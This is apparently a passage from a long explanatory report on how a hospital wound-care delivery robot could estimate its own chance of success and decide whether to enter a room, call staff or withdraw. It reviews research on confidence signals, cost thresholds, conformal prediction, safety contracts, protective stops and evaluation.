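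Cao and colleagues gave the arm, a Sawyer, 300 seconds to arrange nine blocks on a table. They used 30 runs to build its records and another 30 to test the predictions. In 20 runs of each set, they altered camera settings such as brightness and colour, which could make the arm miss or confuse blocks. The predictions began to separate successful from failed runs early in the task and separated them well by the halfway point. The assumption checks gave earlier warning than the progress measures. Gautam and colleagues had already found a similar pattern with a simulated robot that had to reach its charger. In 41 runs in each of four mazes, the robot took longer when the checks detected more violations, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89.

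The method did worse when something happened that the designers had not prepared for. In one run, a person spent a minute moving each block away as the Sawyer arm reached for it. The check for moving objects didn't work properly, and the arm's records contained nothing similar, so the assumption checks alone kept predicting success, although the arm could not have finished if the person had continued. The progress measures revealed the problem after 30 to 40 seconds. In a simulated test, the researchers damaged a robot's steering more severely than in any of its past runs. The checks detected the violated assumptions, but the robot still predicted that it would arrive on time.

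Both failures could happen on a ward, where a confused patient might keep moving the bedside table. The tests also measured success mainly by time. A robot that delivered the kit quickly but pulled out an infusion line on the way would have succeeded by that standard. The wound-care team would need records of contact, deliveries to the wrong table and distress as well as delays, and would have to stage failures to collect some of them. The team would also have to write a lot of code. The maze robot's checks and predictions took over 2,700 lines, compared with about 1,100 for its navigation software.

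### Simulating the task many times

A robot with a good computer model of itself and its surroundings can simulate the task repeatedly and count how often it goes well. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) includes this in a framework called factorized machine self-confidence. Its five factors include the quality of the robot's planning, the accuracy of its model and its past experience. *Outcome assessment* is the factor closest to an estimate of success.

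The designers or users first choose the worst result they would accept. The software then simulates the task many times. *U* is the average amount by which the runs exceed this limit, counting runs that don't exceed it as zero. *L* is the average amount by which they fall short of it, counting runs that don't fall short as zero. In its simplest form, the score is (*U* − *L*)/(*U* + *L*), which ranges from −1 to 1.

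This score reflects how early or late the deliveries are as well as how often they are late, so it isn't the probability of meeting the deadline. If half the wound-care robot's simulated deliveries arrive five minutes early and the other half arrive one minute late, *U* is 2.5, *L* is 0.5 and the score is 0.67, although half the deliveries miss the deadline. Israelsen and colleagues offer a version that ignores the margins and uses only the odds of an acceptable result, which here are 1 to 1 and give a score of 0. They recommend it for tasks that simply succeed or fail. It suits a hospital better, because arriving early on some deliveries doesn't make up for pulling out a patient's tube on another.

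Their main example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to cross a road network without being caught by a pursuer. In 10,000 runs of one scenario, the pursuer caught the vehicle slightly more often than it reached its destination, so the vehicle's score was negative. The vehicle was already following the best possible plan, so the score was low because the situation was hard. A similar result for the wound-care robot would be a reason to move the chair rather than rewrite the software.

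*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested whether a robot's estimate of its own ability helps people. In an online study, 155 participants tried to get a simulated robot across a grid containing obstacles, debris and craters. They could steer it themselves, let it drive or abandon the attempt. Before some tasks, they saw a report such as "good confidence", based on 100 simulations of the robot driving itself. Participants failed significantly less often with these reports than without them, and the effect was moderate. They also gave up more often, perhaps because the reports had warned them that the task was hard. In a hospital, that may be acceptable, since a nurse who gets such a warning can make the delivery in person.

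However, the wording can hide how often a delivery is late. The researchers in this study used a different formula to turn the ratio of gains to losses into a score, and called any score from 0.75 to 1 "very good". For the delivery that is late half the time, the gains are five times the losses, so their formula would give it a score of about 0.99 and the robot would report "very good confidence".

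Detailed simulation also takes time. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, simulated a wheeled robot that had 60 seconds of driving time to reach its goal. Each assessment used only ten rehearsals but took about 46 seconds, a long time for a robot to stand in a ward corridor. To avoid repeating the assessment needlessly, the researchers added a check that takes 0.003 seconds. It compares the robot's actual position with the positions predicted in the rehearsals and triggers a new assessment if they disagree.

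The check was tested in 20 simulated runs under each of three conditions. Average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.88 when the robot's model included a rough patch of floor, 0.16 when it omitted the patch, and 0.08 when it omitted a wall across the route. So the check can reveal a bad model, but mostly after the robot has run into whatever the model is missing. In a patient room, the missing object could be the infusion line. The patient is even harder to model, because the software would need to represent realistically how a drowsy or confused person reacts to a robot arriving at the bedside.

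### Reading the signals inside a learned controller

Many newer robot arms use a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Engineers can't easily list the assumptions inside such a network, but they can look inside it for signals that correlate with success.

One obvious way to estimate whether a robot will succeed is to measure how strongly its network favours the movement it has chosen. Some of these models work in small steps, and at each step they assign a probability to every possible next movement. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tested this signal in one such model, OpenVLA, on 100 simulated set-ups kept out of training. Its AUROC for telling failures from successes was 0.45, slightly worse than chance. One explanation is that a network can assign a high probability to its next movement even after the gripper has missed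 the object.

Godwin then retrained the model on pairs of moments from successful and failed attempts at the same task, pushing its confidence in the successful attempt at least 0.2 above its confidence in the failed one. The AUROC rose to 0.74, averaged over three training runs. But the retraining also changed how the arm moved, and average successes fell from 58 to 55 out of 100. He also tried leaving the model unchanged and training a simple formula to read its internal activity. This gave an AUROC of 0.64, and the gap between the two methods could be due to chance. The wound-care team might well prefer the simple formula, because they would not have to retest the arm's behaviour. Godwin did not test calibration, so neither signal is ready to use as a probability.

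*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measures roughly how familiar a situation is, using the robot's neural network's own representation of the scene, the instruction and the arm's position. The researchers label each moment of the successful demonstrations with a random string of +1s and −1s, and train a small add-on network to predict the labels. For a situation that occurs many times with different labels, the best prediction is their average, which is close to zero. For a rare situation, the add-on network can memorise the labels, so its output stays large. The squared output is roughly one divided by the number of similar examples, so it is about 1 for a situation that occurred once and 0.01 for one that occurred 100 times. The method also accounts for how far the task has progressed, since an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after one. Finally, the researchers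 use recorded successes and failures to convert the score into a probability.

On a set of simulated tasks, VLAConf had a higher calibration error than a predictor that always reports the average success rate, 0.062 against 0.017. But it was better at ranking successful runs above failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.876 against 0.5, and it had the better Brier score, 0.068 against 0.094. In another simulated test, a stronger model briefly took over in the 10% of runs that VLAConf rated riskiest. Success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%, compared with 89.7% when the researchers chose a similar number of runs at random. They ranked the runs after recording them in full, so a robot that had to decide during the task might gain less.

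The evidence from real robots is weaker. Huang and colleagues ran 151 trials with a Franka arm, a common laboratory model, on three tasks. The right-hand column below follows from their success counts, and gives the Brier score for stating each task's observed success rate every time:

| Task | Successes | VLAConf's Brier score | Brier score of a constant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.0527 | 0.0384 |
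| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.1545 | 0.1531 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.2713 | 0.2500 |

The constant estimate does better on all three tasks. The comparison slightly favors it, because it uses the exact success rate, which nobody knows until the trials are over. The researchers conclude that the signal remains informative on a real arm, but they report no AUROC for the real trials, and these scores do not establish that conclusion. So there is good evidence that the method can tell a good attempt from a bad one in simulation, but not yet on a physical robot.

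### What the robot can know from the doorway

The wound-care robot has to estimate whether it can do the job before it goes in, when it has the least information. In Huang and colleagues' tests with OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that succeeded in 78% of simulated tasks, VLAConf had a Brier score of 0.161 when it used only the first image. Predicting a 78% chance of success every time would have scored about 0.17, so the first image added little. Halfway through the task, VLAConf's score had improved to 0.107. Godwin's signal would help even less at the door, because he calculated it only after 130 or 260 steps of movement.

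How much a robot can see also affects how soon it can make reliable predictions. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the assumption checks gave good early predictions for the Sawyer arm and for the robot looking for its charger, both of which had an overhead camera that showed the whole scene. In a different simulated maze, a robot that could sense only the squares around it had to travel further before its predictions became reliable. A robot at the door of a patient room is more like the one with the limited view, especially if a curtain hides half the room.

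Breaking the job into steps and recording what each one requires helps a robot estimate whether it can do the job. *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020) describes software that does this for a small humanoid robot, demonstrated on simple instructed tasks. For each action, the software stores the conditions that must hold at the start, those that must hold throughout, and a probability of success. If the robot has no record for a whole task, the software multiplies the probabilities of the steps. For the wound-care robot at the door, these might be 98% for reaching the bedside, 96% for placing the kit and 99% for leaving, which multiply to about 93%. This works only if each figure is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded.

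The 96% might also depend on something the robot can't see. Suppose it places the kit successfully 96% of the time on a clear table, but only 20% of the time on a cluttered one. The curtain hides the table, which was clear on three-quarters of past visits. The robot's best estimate for this step is then 0.75 × 96% + 0.25 × 20%, or 77%. That figure would be well calibrated over many visits, but the robot would give the same estimate whether the table was clear or cluttered. To do better, it needs to see the table or hear about it from someone who can, because no calculation at the door can determine whether the table is clear.

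### Cameras in the room

A camera on the wall or ceiling could provide that view. *ActOR* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combined a wall camera with the head camera of a humanoid robot that clears up operating rooms after surgery. Software merges the two views into a shared map of objects and their positions, which a large language model uses to plan the robot's actions.

The researchers ran 60 simulated trials with the wall camera and 60 without it, with at least one target object initially hidden from the robot. The robot had to explore an average of 1.05 times per trial without the camera and 0.12 times with it. With the camera, perception failures fell from 13 to 1, and successful trials rose from 40 to 48. The researchers acknowledge that the rise in successful trials could be due to chance, but the drop in exploration is large. Less exploration would also be valuable in a patient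 room, where every extra movement risks catching a tube.

A real robot then had to find a bottle in a mock operating room and put it in a biohazard bin. It succeeded in 14 of 20 trials. The bottle always started out of the robot's sight, and in every successful trial the wall camera located it without any exploring. Five of the six failures happened because the image-recognition model missed the bottle or mistook it for something else. A better view therefore did not guarantee that the software would recognise the object, and a transparent infusion line is much harder to spot than a bottle.

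The map can also go out of date. In some of the simulated trials, the researchers moved the target at least half a metre without updating the map. The robot succeeded in 11 of 18 such trials when it could update the map and try again, but in only 3 of 18 when it had to stop at the first failed action.

Zhang and colleagues assumed that nobody would be in the room, and their system doesn't calculate a chance of success. Their study therefore supports using room cameras to inform a robot's self-assessment, but it doesn't test such an assessment. An occupied patient room would also raise problems that an empty operating room doesn't. The camera would film the patient sleeping, washing and talking to visitors, and a drawn curtain could block its view. The researchers point out that their system sends data to outside companies' models, which is a privacy concern in a hospital. A simpler sensor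 might be enough for some questions. For example, a pressure pad could show whether the patient is in bed without recording images.

### Facts that only staff or records can supply

Some of the information the robot needs isn't visible. A camera might show a patient sitting on the edge of the bed, but not that she fell yesterday or has just taken a sedative. It can't show whether she agreed to robot visits or whether a test result has just put her under isolation precautions. The robot has to get these facts from the nurse or the patient record, and should store the time and source of each one. A fall-risk score from last week may not apply to a patient who had surgery this morning.

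The robot should also treat a fact missing from the patient's record differently from a table it can't see. It can reasonably use past visits to estimate how often tables are clear, because the likely result of being wrong is a kit on the floor. If it did the same with fall risk, it could rate a room highly because most patients on the ward are steady on their feet, and then drive up to one who isn't. The draft safeguards bar the robot from visiting patients at risk of falling, so if the record doesn't state a patient's fall risk, the robot should ask the nurse, however high its estimate for the rest of the job.

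## Deciding whether to enter, call staff or withdraw

Suppose the wound-care robot is at the door and estimates a 97% chance of putting the kit on the table without help. Whether that is good enough depends on how bad a failure would be, and in some rooms no estimate would be high enough.

### Rules that no estimate can override

The robot first checks a list of prohibitions. Whatever the estimate, the draft operating conditions and safeguards prohibit it from entering an isolation room or the room of a patient who is at risk of falling or hasn't agreed to robot visits.

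One reason is that the estimate covers only what the delivery standard measures. The robot could be 99.9% likely to deliver a kit to an isolation room and still carry an infection out on its wheels. The estimate can also be most misleading where the danger is greatest, as when the camera misses a transparent infusion line. A rule that relies on the nurse's report of the line isn't affected by that camera error.

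Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, sort such limits into four kinds, with examples from self-driving cars. An ethical limit might stop the car from handing control to a drowsy driver. A legal limit might stop it from driving itself in a school zone, and a technical one from driving itself in snow, which interferes with its sensors. Tentative limits, the fourth kind, are cautious starting points that people can relax as they gain experience. A hospital could label its own rules the same way. A "daytime only" rule might be tentative, but the rule requiring the patient's agreement should not be relaxed, however many deliveries go well. The robot doesn't have to know the reason for a limit, which Basich and colleagues consider an advantage because people can then impose limits based on knowledge the robot lacks.

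The team also has to decide what the robot does when a rule keeps it out of a room. The robot should call a nurse if having one present would solve the problem, as with a closed curtain. Otherwise, as with an isolation room, it should refuse to enter and tell the nurse, who can then take the kit in.

### Where the threshold comes from

In the remaining rooms, the robot can compare costs. Let *p* be its chance of success alone, *c* the cost of calling staff, and *H* the extra cost if it enters alone and fails. Entering costs (1 − *p*) × *H* on average. Calling costs *c*, assuming that the delivery then goes well. Entering is cheaper when

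(1 − *p*) × *H* < *c*, which means *p* > 1 − *c*/*H*.

Suppose a call takes five minutes of a nurse's time, and a failure takes 500 minutes on average, including looking after the patient, replacing equipment and reporting the incident. The threshold is then 1 − 5/500, or 99%, so the robot with the 97% estimate should call staff.

| True chance of success | Average cost of entering (nurse-minutes) | Cost of calling | Better choice | Average loss from the wrong choice |
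|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25 | 5 | Call | 20 |
| 97% | 15 | 5 | Call | 10 |
| 99% | 5 | 5 | Either | 0 |
| 99.5% | 2.5 | 5 | Enter | 2.5 |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 5 | Enter | 4.5 |

A robot that is 95% reliable but enters, perhaps because it estimates its reliability at 99.5%, loses an average of 20 minutes per delivery compared with calling. The opposite error, in which a 99.5% reliable robot calls because it estimates its reliability at 95%, loses only 2.5 minutes, an eighth as much. Calling can lose at most five minutes in this model, while entering can lose up to 495. This is a good reason to set the threshold for entering a little high, as long as the extra calls don't lead staff to ignore the robot.

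Both *c* and *H* can change during the day. On a busy night, a call might take a nurse away from a sicker patient, so the team might raise *c* to 15, which would lower the threshold to 0.97. But with fewer staff about, a failure would also take longer to discover, and if *H* tripled as well, the threshold would return to 0.99. A team that updated only *c* would lower the robot's threshold for entering when fewer staff are near enough to help.

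Sometimes asking a question first leads to a smaller average loss than either entering or calling staff straight away. Suppose an open wardrobe door hides the table, which is clear on three visits out of four. The robot would succeed 99.8% of the time if the table is clear and 60% if it is cluttered, so its overall chance of success is about 90%. The average loss from entering would then be about 51 minutes, against five for a call. But the robot could also message the nurse who has just left the room and ask whether the table is clear, which might take one minute of her time. If it is clear, the robot enters, with an average loss of one minute. If it isn't, the robot calls, with a loss of five. The average loss, including the nurse's minute, is 1 + 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5, or three minutes.

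All of this depends on the robot's probabilities being right. If the deliveries it rates at 99% succeed only 95% of the time, the threshold gives no protection.

### Why serious injury needs its own limit

The 500-minute figure is an average over very different failures. For example, nine in ten might each count as a loss of 50 minutes, because the robot drops the kit or gets stuck, and the tenth might count as a loss of 4,550 minutes, because the robot pulls out a patient's line.

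Suppose the robot makes 20 deliveries a day, each with exactly a 99% chance of success. Over 50 days it makes 1,000 deliveries and saves 5,000 minutes of calls. It also fails ten times. Those failures lose 5,000 minutes, and one of them injures a patient. By the formula, the hospital has broken even, but the injured patient doesn't benefit from the saved time. The formula would also allow more injuries whenever nurses' time became more valuable, which is hard to defend to patients.

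The hospital should therefore set a separate limit on the chance of serious injury, such as one in 100,000 entries, and no saving should justify exceeding it. The robot's self-assessment can't show that it meets such a limit. Even if the robot never injured anyone, it would need about 300,000 entries before the team could be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. At 20 deliveries a day, that would take 41 years. Most of the evidence has to come from things engineers can test separately, such as how hard the arm can push, how fast the robot moves near the bed and how reliably it stops. Safety engineers already use limits of this kind for robots that work near people. For example, *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses a target of less than one in a million for the chance of a dangerous failure per hour.

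### Learning how much staff will allow

So far the robot has only a few choices, and the team has fixed their costs in advance. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe a robot that learns from people how much help to use in each situation. It can work at four levels:

| Level | What the person does | For the wound-care robot |
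|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Performs the action | Nurse takes the kit in |
| 1: verified | Approves the action beforehand | Nurse approves the entry on a phone |
| 2: supervised | Watches, and can take over | Nurse walks alongside, or an operator watches by video |
| 3: unsupervised | Nothing | Robot goes in, and nobody watches |

For each situation and action, designers list the levels the robot may use. The robot chooses the level on that list with the lowest expected total cost, which includes the person's time. It learns the likely cost from feedback. A person can approve or disapprove a request at level 1, and can override the robot at level 2. If the robot predicts that a level outside its list would have a lower expected cost, it must ask a person for permission before trying it. Basich and colleagues call this *gated exploration*. In the 2022 paper, they prove that a robot following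 this procedure stays within the limits a person would accept, provided it starts within them.

The test used a simulated robot that delivered packages on a university campus, where it had to cross roads and get through doors. At first it could use only levels 0 and 1 at these obstacles. In the first run of a fixed delivery task, it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions and performed 41.7% unsupervised. By run 25, it performed half its actions under supervision. By run 150, it performed 87.5% unsupervised, left 12.5% to a person and no longer used the two levels in between. It had then received about 275 pieces of feedback and chose the most efficient level in almost every situation it could still reach. When the destination changed at random, it needed about 450 runs and 375 pieces of feedback to do as well across the whole campus.

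Basich and colleagues define "competence" as the optimal level of autonomy for a robot that knows exactly how the person will respond. That level depends on what the person permits, and they write that it is "explicitly not a measure of the competence of the underlying agent's fundamental abilities". A robot that could deliver kits perfectly would have low competence in this sense if the nurse never let it in alone. More worryingly, if a busy nurse approves every request without looking, the robot will learn that it belongs at a high level of autonomy, whether or not it can do the job. The proof about staying within limits also concerns what the person would accept, and the person can be wrong.

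People also differ in when they intervene. In a prototype self-driving car, two safety drivers' overrides correlated with different features of the situation, so two nurses could teach the same robot different limits. Inconsistent feedback also slows learning. In a driving simulation, a person who gave the expected response 80% of the time had to provide roughly twice as much feedback as one who gave it at least 90% of the time.

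Feedback sometimes seems inconsistent only because the robot ignores something the person considers. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who approves half of a robot's requests to open closed doors. Once the robot takes door size into account, it finds that the person approves all the light doors and none of the heavy ones. The software looks for such patterns in information the robot already collects but doesn't use. In simulated deliveries to random destinations, the robot with this ability reached the right level of autonomy almost everywhere, while the version without it improved by only a few percentage points. On a ward, a nurse's refusals might depend on which patients have just had a sedative, which the robot could discover only if it had access to the medication record.

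The method assumes that the person understands the robot well enough to stop it from attempting something it can't do. New ward staff won't understand it that well, at least at first. The wound-care team could still use staff feedback to learn which requests are worth a nurse's time, but it should record the outcome of every delivery separately and never count an approval as a success.

### Conformal prediction as a rule for asking

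Another approach lets the team choose a failure rate and uses past cases to derive the rule for when the robot asks for help. It relies on *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers. KnowNo, the system presented in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), applies this method to robots that use a large language model to plan their next step.

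Suppose a nurse tells the wound-care robot to put the kit "on the table", and the room has both a bedside table and a table over the bed. The language model first writes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each one a probability. These probabilities may be badly calibrated, so the team corrects for that in four steps:

1. It collects a *calibration set* of past cases, say 99, and labels the correct option in each.
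2. It gives each case a score of one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. It puts the scores in order. For a target of 90%, it takes the 90th lowest of the 99. Suppose this is 0.7.
4. In a new room, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7, or 0.3.

If the model scores the bedside table at 0.55 and the other table at 0.35, the robot keeps both as options and asks the nurse which she means. If the scores are 0.85 and 0.10, the robot keeps only the bedside table and acts.

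The 90% comes from ranking the new case's score alongside those of the 99 old cases. If the new case resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the robot has kept the correct option. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration cases and a stricter calculation that allows for an unlucky sample. For jobs with several steps, they treat the whole job as one case and score it by the step where the model gave the correct option the lowest probability. In their experiments, KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

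The guarantee holds only on average, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, and only if the calibration cases and the new ones are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix of situations. A new ward or a new type of bed can break that assumption. Even when the assumption holds, an average of 90% could consist of 98% in the easy four-fifths of rooms and 58% in the rest.

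The guarantee also counts jobs that succeed because someone helped. For example, a robot might receive 100 requests, ask for help with 60 and handle 40 alone. If all 60 assisted jobs succeed and ten of the others fail, the robot meets its 90% target, even though a quarter of the jobs it did alone failed. Its *coverage*, the share of requests it clears itself to handle alone, is 40%. The guarantee limits false clearances as a share of all requests, not as a share of unaccompanied entries, and a hospital needs to know both rates.

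KnowNo's guarantee has another gap. It covers choosing the right plan, not carrying it out. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, note that it assumes a robot that can accurately execute any plan it chooses. Their own system drops that assumption. The robot's controller proposes ten movements, a learned model predicts what each would lead to, and a vision-language model describes the results in words. The same kind of model then chooses among the descriptions and an extra option, "none of the above". After the conformal step, there are three possible outcomes:

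- If one movement remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks the person a question.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and correct its movements.

If all ten of the robot's predicted attempts to place the kit end with its arm against a drip stand, it should call a nurse rather than ask a question, since no answer would help.

Yuan and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a real arm, which put a cup in one of two bins and a peg in one of two holes. In the cup task, picking among the proposed movements without calibration raised the success rate by 45 percentage points when the instruction was clear, but by 15 when it was ambiguous. Calibrating the choice and asking questions added another 15 points, or three trials out of 20, in the ambiguous cases. A person had to intervene in 6% of the steps, compared with 10%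 if the person decided when to step in and 16% if disagreement between several networks triggered the request.

The target was only 85%. If 15% of all requests ended in failures like those in the earlier example, they would take up an average of 75 nurse-minutes per request, compared with five for calling staff every time. A 99% target would not have helped, because the highest target that 80 calibration cases can support is 80/81, or 98.8%. Above that, the robot has to keep every option, so it always asks. The guarantee also assumes that the descriptions match what the movements would do. If the learned model doesn't predict that a soft tube will snag, "places the kit on the table" will look like a good option.

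Much higher targets are realistic for narrower questions. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* uses conformal prediction at 99.99% to predict where a person near a robot might be. By the same arithmetic, this takes at least 9,999 calibration cases, which can come from recordings of human movement but not from a ward's deliveries. The resulting zones had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than those from a standard method that assumes a constant walking speed. They still met the target for dangerous failures, while a version that assumed errors followed a bell curve did not. The wound-care robot could use such zones to keep its arm away from the patient, regardless of its estimate about the delivery.

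### Reassessing inside the room

Once the robot is in the room, the decision changes because leaving also has risks. Suppose the robot is beside the bed when a visitor moves a chair. If it withdraws at once, there is a 1% chance of a failure, counted as 500 minutes, and a nurse spends five minutes finishing the job, for an average of ten minutes. If it continues with a 98% chance of placing the kit and getting out, the average is also ten minutes. With these figures, it should continue if its chance of success is above 98%, although it needed 99% to enter. The fixed rules still apply, so the robot must leave if the patient asks it to.

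The robot first has to detect that something has changed. To avoid needless reassessment, Conlon and colleagues developed a quick check that uses a *surprise index*, the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. Suppose the robot assigns probabilities of 80% to finding one person in the room, 14% to two, 5% to three and 1% to four. The index is 0.06 (0.05 + 0.01) if it detects two people and 0.01 if it detects three. If it is set to reassess when the index falls below 0.05, it would do so after detecting three people but not two.

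A higher trigger makes the robot reassess more often. In simulations of seven trigger settings, higher triggers kept the robot's confidence more accurate but took more of its time. Conlon and colleagues then tried the system on a real robot in ten demonstration runs, placing a box in its path each time. The robot stopped, reassessed and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove it round the box, and it then reported "very good confidence" and finished alone. The supervisor was one of the researchers, and the box carried markers the robot could read, so the runs show that the parts work together but not how a nurse would cope with such messages.

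A robot that monitors only its position, as in those experiments, gets a late warning. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) tested an earlier version of the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. This version compared the hazards in view with those on the vehicle's map, so the vehicle could react before reaching them. It completed significantly more deliveries than a vehicle that relied on its initial estimate when the researchers moved the hazards during the journey, and did equally well when nothing moved. The wound-care robot should monitor people, tubes and furniture as well as its position.

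Sometimes the problem is in the robot itself. Thierauf, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices*, built a robot that records how often each action succeeds, with separate records for different faults. If its gripper fails to close, the software checks which set of records best fits the latest results, and might infer that the gripper has jammed. It then uses the success rates from previous jams to predict how the rest of the job will go. It can reject an instruction that is certain to fail and suggest another plan. If the wound-care robot's gripper wouldn't open over the table, the robot could use this method to decide to take the kit away and call a nurse instead of trying repeatedly beside the patient. But the software needs one failed action before it can infer anything, which is acceptable when a gripper sticks but not when the failure tears out a patient's line.

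A full reassessment is also too slow for a robot that may be in somebody's way. Inside the room, the robot needs a short list of responses that the team has worked out beforehand.

### Safety contracts for each task

A *task safety contract* is one way to write such a list. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) introduce these contracts in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* as part of SafeGate, software that checks spoken or written commands before a robot acts on them.

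A language model first lists the hazards of the command, the surroundings and the person whom the robot is serving, along with any important facts that are missing. The software matches each hazard to a template written by people, which states how to prevent it. Fixed rules then produce one of three decisions. SafeGate rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented. It defers to a person if it doesn't know whether a severe hazard is preventable, if a hazard has no template, if a critical fact is missing, or if the language model is unsure about a critical hazard. Otherwise it authorises the command and writes a contract with three kinds of condition:

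| Condition | When the software checks it | Example for the wound-care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant: must always hold | After each action | The route to the door is clear |
| Guard: must hold before a particular action | Before that action | Before reaching over the table, a nurse has confirmed in the last ten minutes that no line is in the way |
| Abort condition: must never hold | Before and after each action | The patient is getting out of bed |

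Before the robot moves, a program steps through the plan to check that it would satisfy the contract. The program repeats these checks during the job.

Obi and colleagues tested the decision stage on 230 written commands. The two rival safety systems, SELP and RoboGuard, could only accept or reject a command, while the two language models used alone could also defer:

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands deferred |
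|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate did much better than the others at separating safe commands from unsafe ones. But the test included only 100 unsafe commands, so SafeGate's true rate of accepting them could still be as high as 3%. The correct response to an ambiguous command was to ask for more information, but SafeGate did so for little more than a quarter of them (right-hand column), which Obi and colleagues present as a sign that it is selective. "Take the kit to the lady by the window" might be such a command, and a robot that guesses could go to the wrong patient.

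The fixed rules also depend on a language model to list the hazards. If the model leaves out the infusion line, no rule will apply to it. SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a household simulator, but the paper describes its tests on a real robot only in general terms. Its templates cover hazards in the home, so a hospital would have to write its own.

The software also checks conditions only before and after each action. A single reach over the table might last several seconds, long enough for the arm to catch a line and pull it out, so something other than these checks must be able to stop the arm partway through.

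### A stop that doesn't depend on the learned software

A *protective stop* uses a small separate controller to halt the motors when a sensor reading crosses a fixed limit. The readings can come from a pressure-sensitive bumper, a force sensor in the arm and a laser scanner. The controller doesn't identify objects or estimate anything. It should share as little as possible with the software that made the entry decision, because otherwise a camera fault that wrongly cleared the robot to enter could also disable the stop.

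Such a controller is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly, but its simplicity also means it misses a lot. A thin tube may not press hard enough on the arm to trigger it, and a bumper can't detect that a patient is frightened. The protective stop can make some failures less harmful, but it doesn't justify a lower threshold for entry.

### What a safe stop means beside a bed

In a factory, a stopped robot is usually a safe one. SafeGate works on a similar principle: once its monitor has halted the robot, it rejects every later action. This prevents the planning software from overriding a safety decision, but it could also leave the robot standing between a patient and the people trying to reach her. None of the systems described above has been through a trial beside an occupied bed, so the responses below are proposals for the wound-care team to test:

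| Situation | Problem with simply stopping | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| A line has caught on the arm | The arm may keep pulling on it, and driving away would be worse | Stop the wheels, let the arm yield to light pressure, call a nurse |
| The patient is leaning on the robot | None, as long as it stays still | Lock the wheels and call a nurse |
| The patient is getting up but isn't touching the robot | It may block the way to the toilet | Back away slowly along a route it has just checked |
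| A resuscitation team is coming | It may block the bed or the door | Move to a parking place, or let staff push it there |
| The robot has lost power | It can't move out of the way | Staff release the brakes by hand and push it |

A robot that has caught a patient's line should stay still, while one blocking a resuscitation team should move away, so no single "safe state" suits both cases. The robot must check whether it is touching anything before it moves, and if it can't determine this, it should stay still and let staff decide.

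Resuscitation is the hardest case because the robot has so little time to leave. A robot four metres from the door, moving at half a metre a second, needs eight seconds to get out, and it may meet the team and their trolley in the doorway. A parking place inside the room may be better. It should be against a wall, away from the door and both sides of the bed, and staff should know where it is. The robot can check from the doorway that the place is free and stay out if a visitor's chair is in it. Requiring a free parking place adds a row to the operating conditions and will rule out some small rooms altogether.

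The robot also needs to be alerted to an emergency. The hospital's alarm system could send it a signal, but the signal might not reach a corner with poor Wi-Fi, so the robot also needs a large button that anyone can press. Even then, the protective stop may prevent the robot from moving away, because the laser scanner will keep detecting people too close to it as they crowd round the bed. The release handle therefore has to disconnect the motors as well as free the wheels, so that one person can push the robot aside without logging in or waiting for it to restart. The team should time this with nurses who have never handled the robot.

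When the robot withdraws with the kit still on board, a nurse has to acknowledge the message, just as for a refusal at the door. The team should also record the withdrawal as a false clearance, even if nobody was hurt. A withdrawal without injury may lose only a few minutes, and recording it separately from injuries will give the team a better figure for *H* than the 500 it started with.

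## Testing whether the self-assessment can be trusted

The entry rules work only if the robot's estimates match what happens when it tries the job. To test this, the assurance team must count successful deliveries and also find out what would have happened in the rooms the robot declined to enter.

### Attempting every job

Suppose the team lets the robot follow its own decisions for 1,000 requests. It decides it can handle 700 alone and fails at seven of them. Nurses deliver the other 300 kits, so nobody learns how the robot would have done. The team therefore can't tell from its records how many failures the robot caught. It caught 300 of 307 if it would have failed at every delivery it refused, but it caught none and made 300 unnecessary calls if it would have succeeded at all of them.

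This is the *selective labels problem*. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains it with small loans. A lender's records show whether approved borrowers repaid, but a rejected applicant has nothing to repay, so the lender can't tell how well a computer model would do if it approved some of the people loan officers rejected. Without further assumptions, the lender can calculate only a best case and a worst case.

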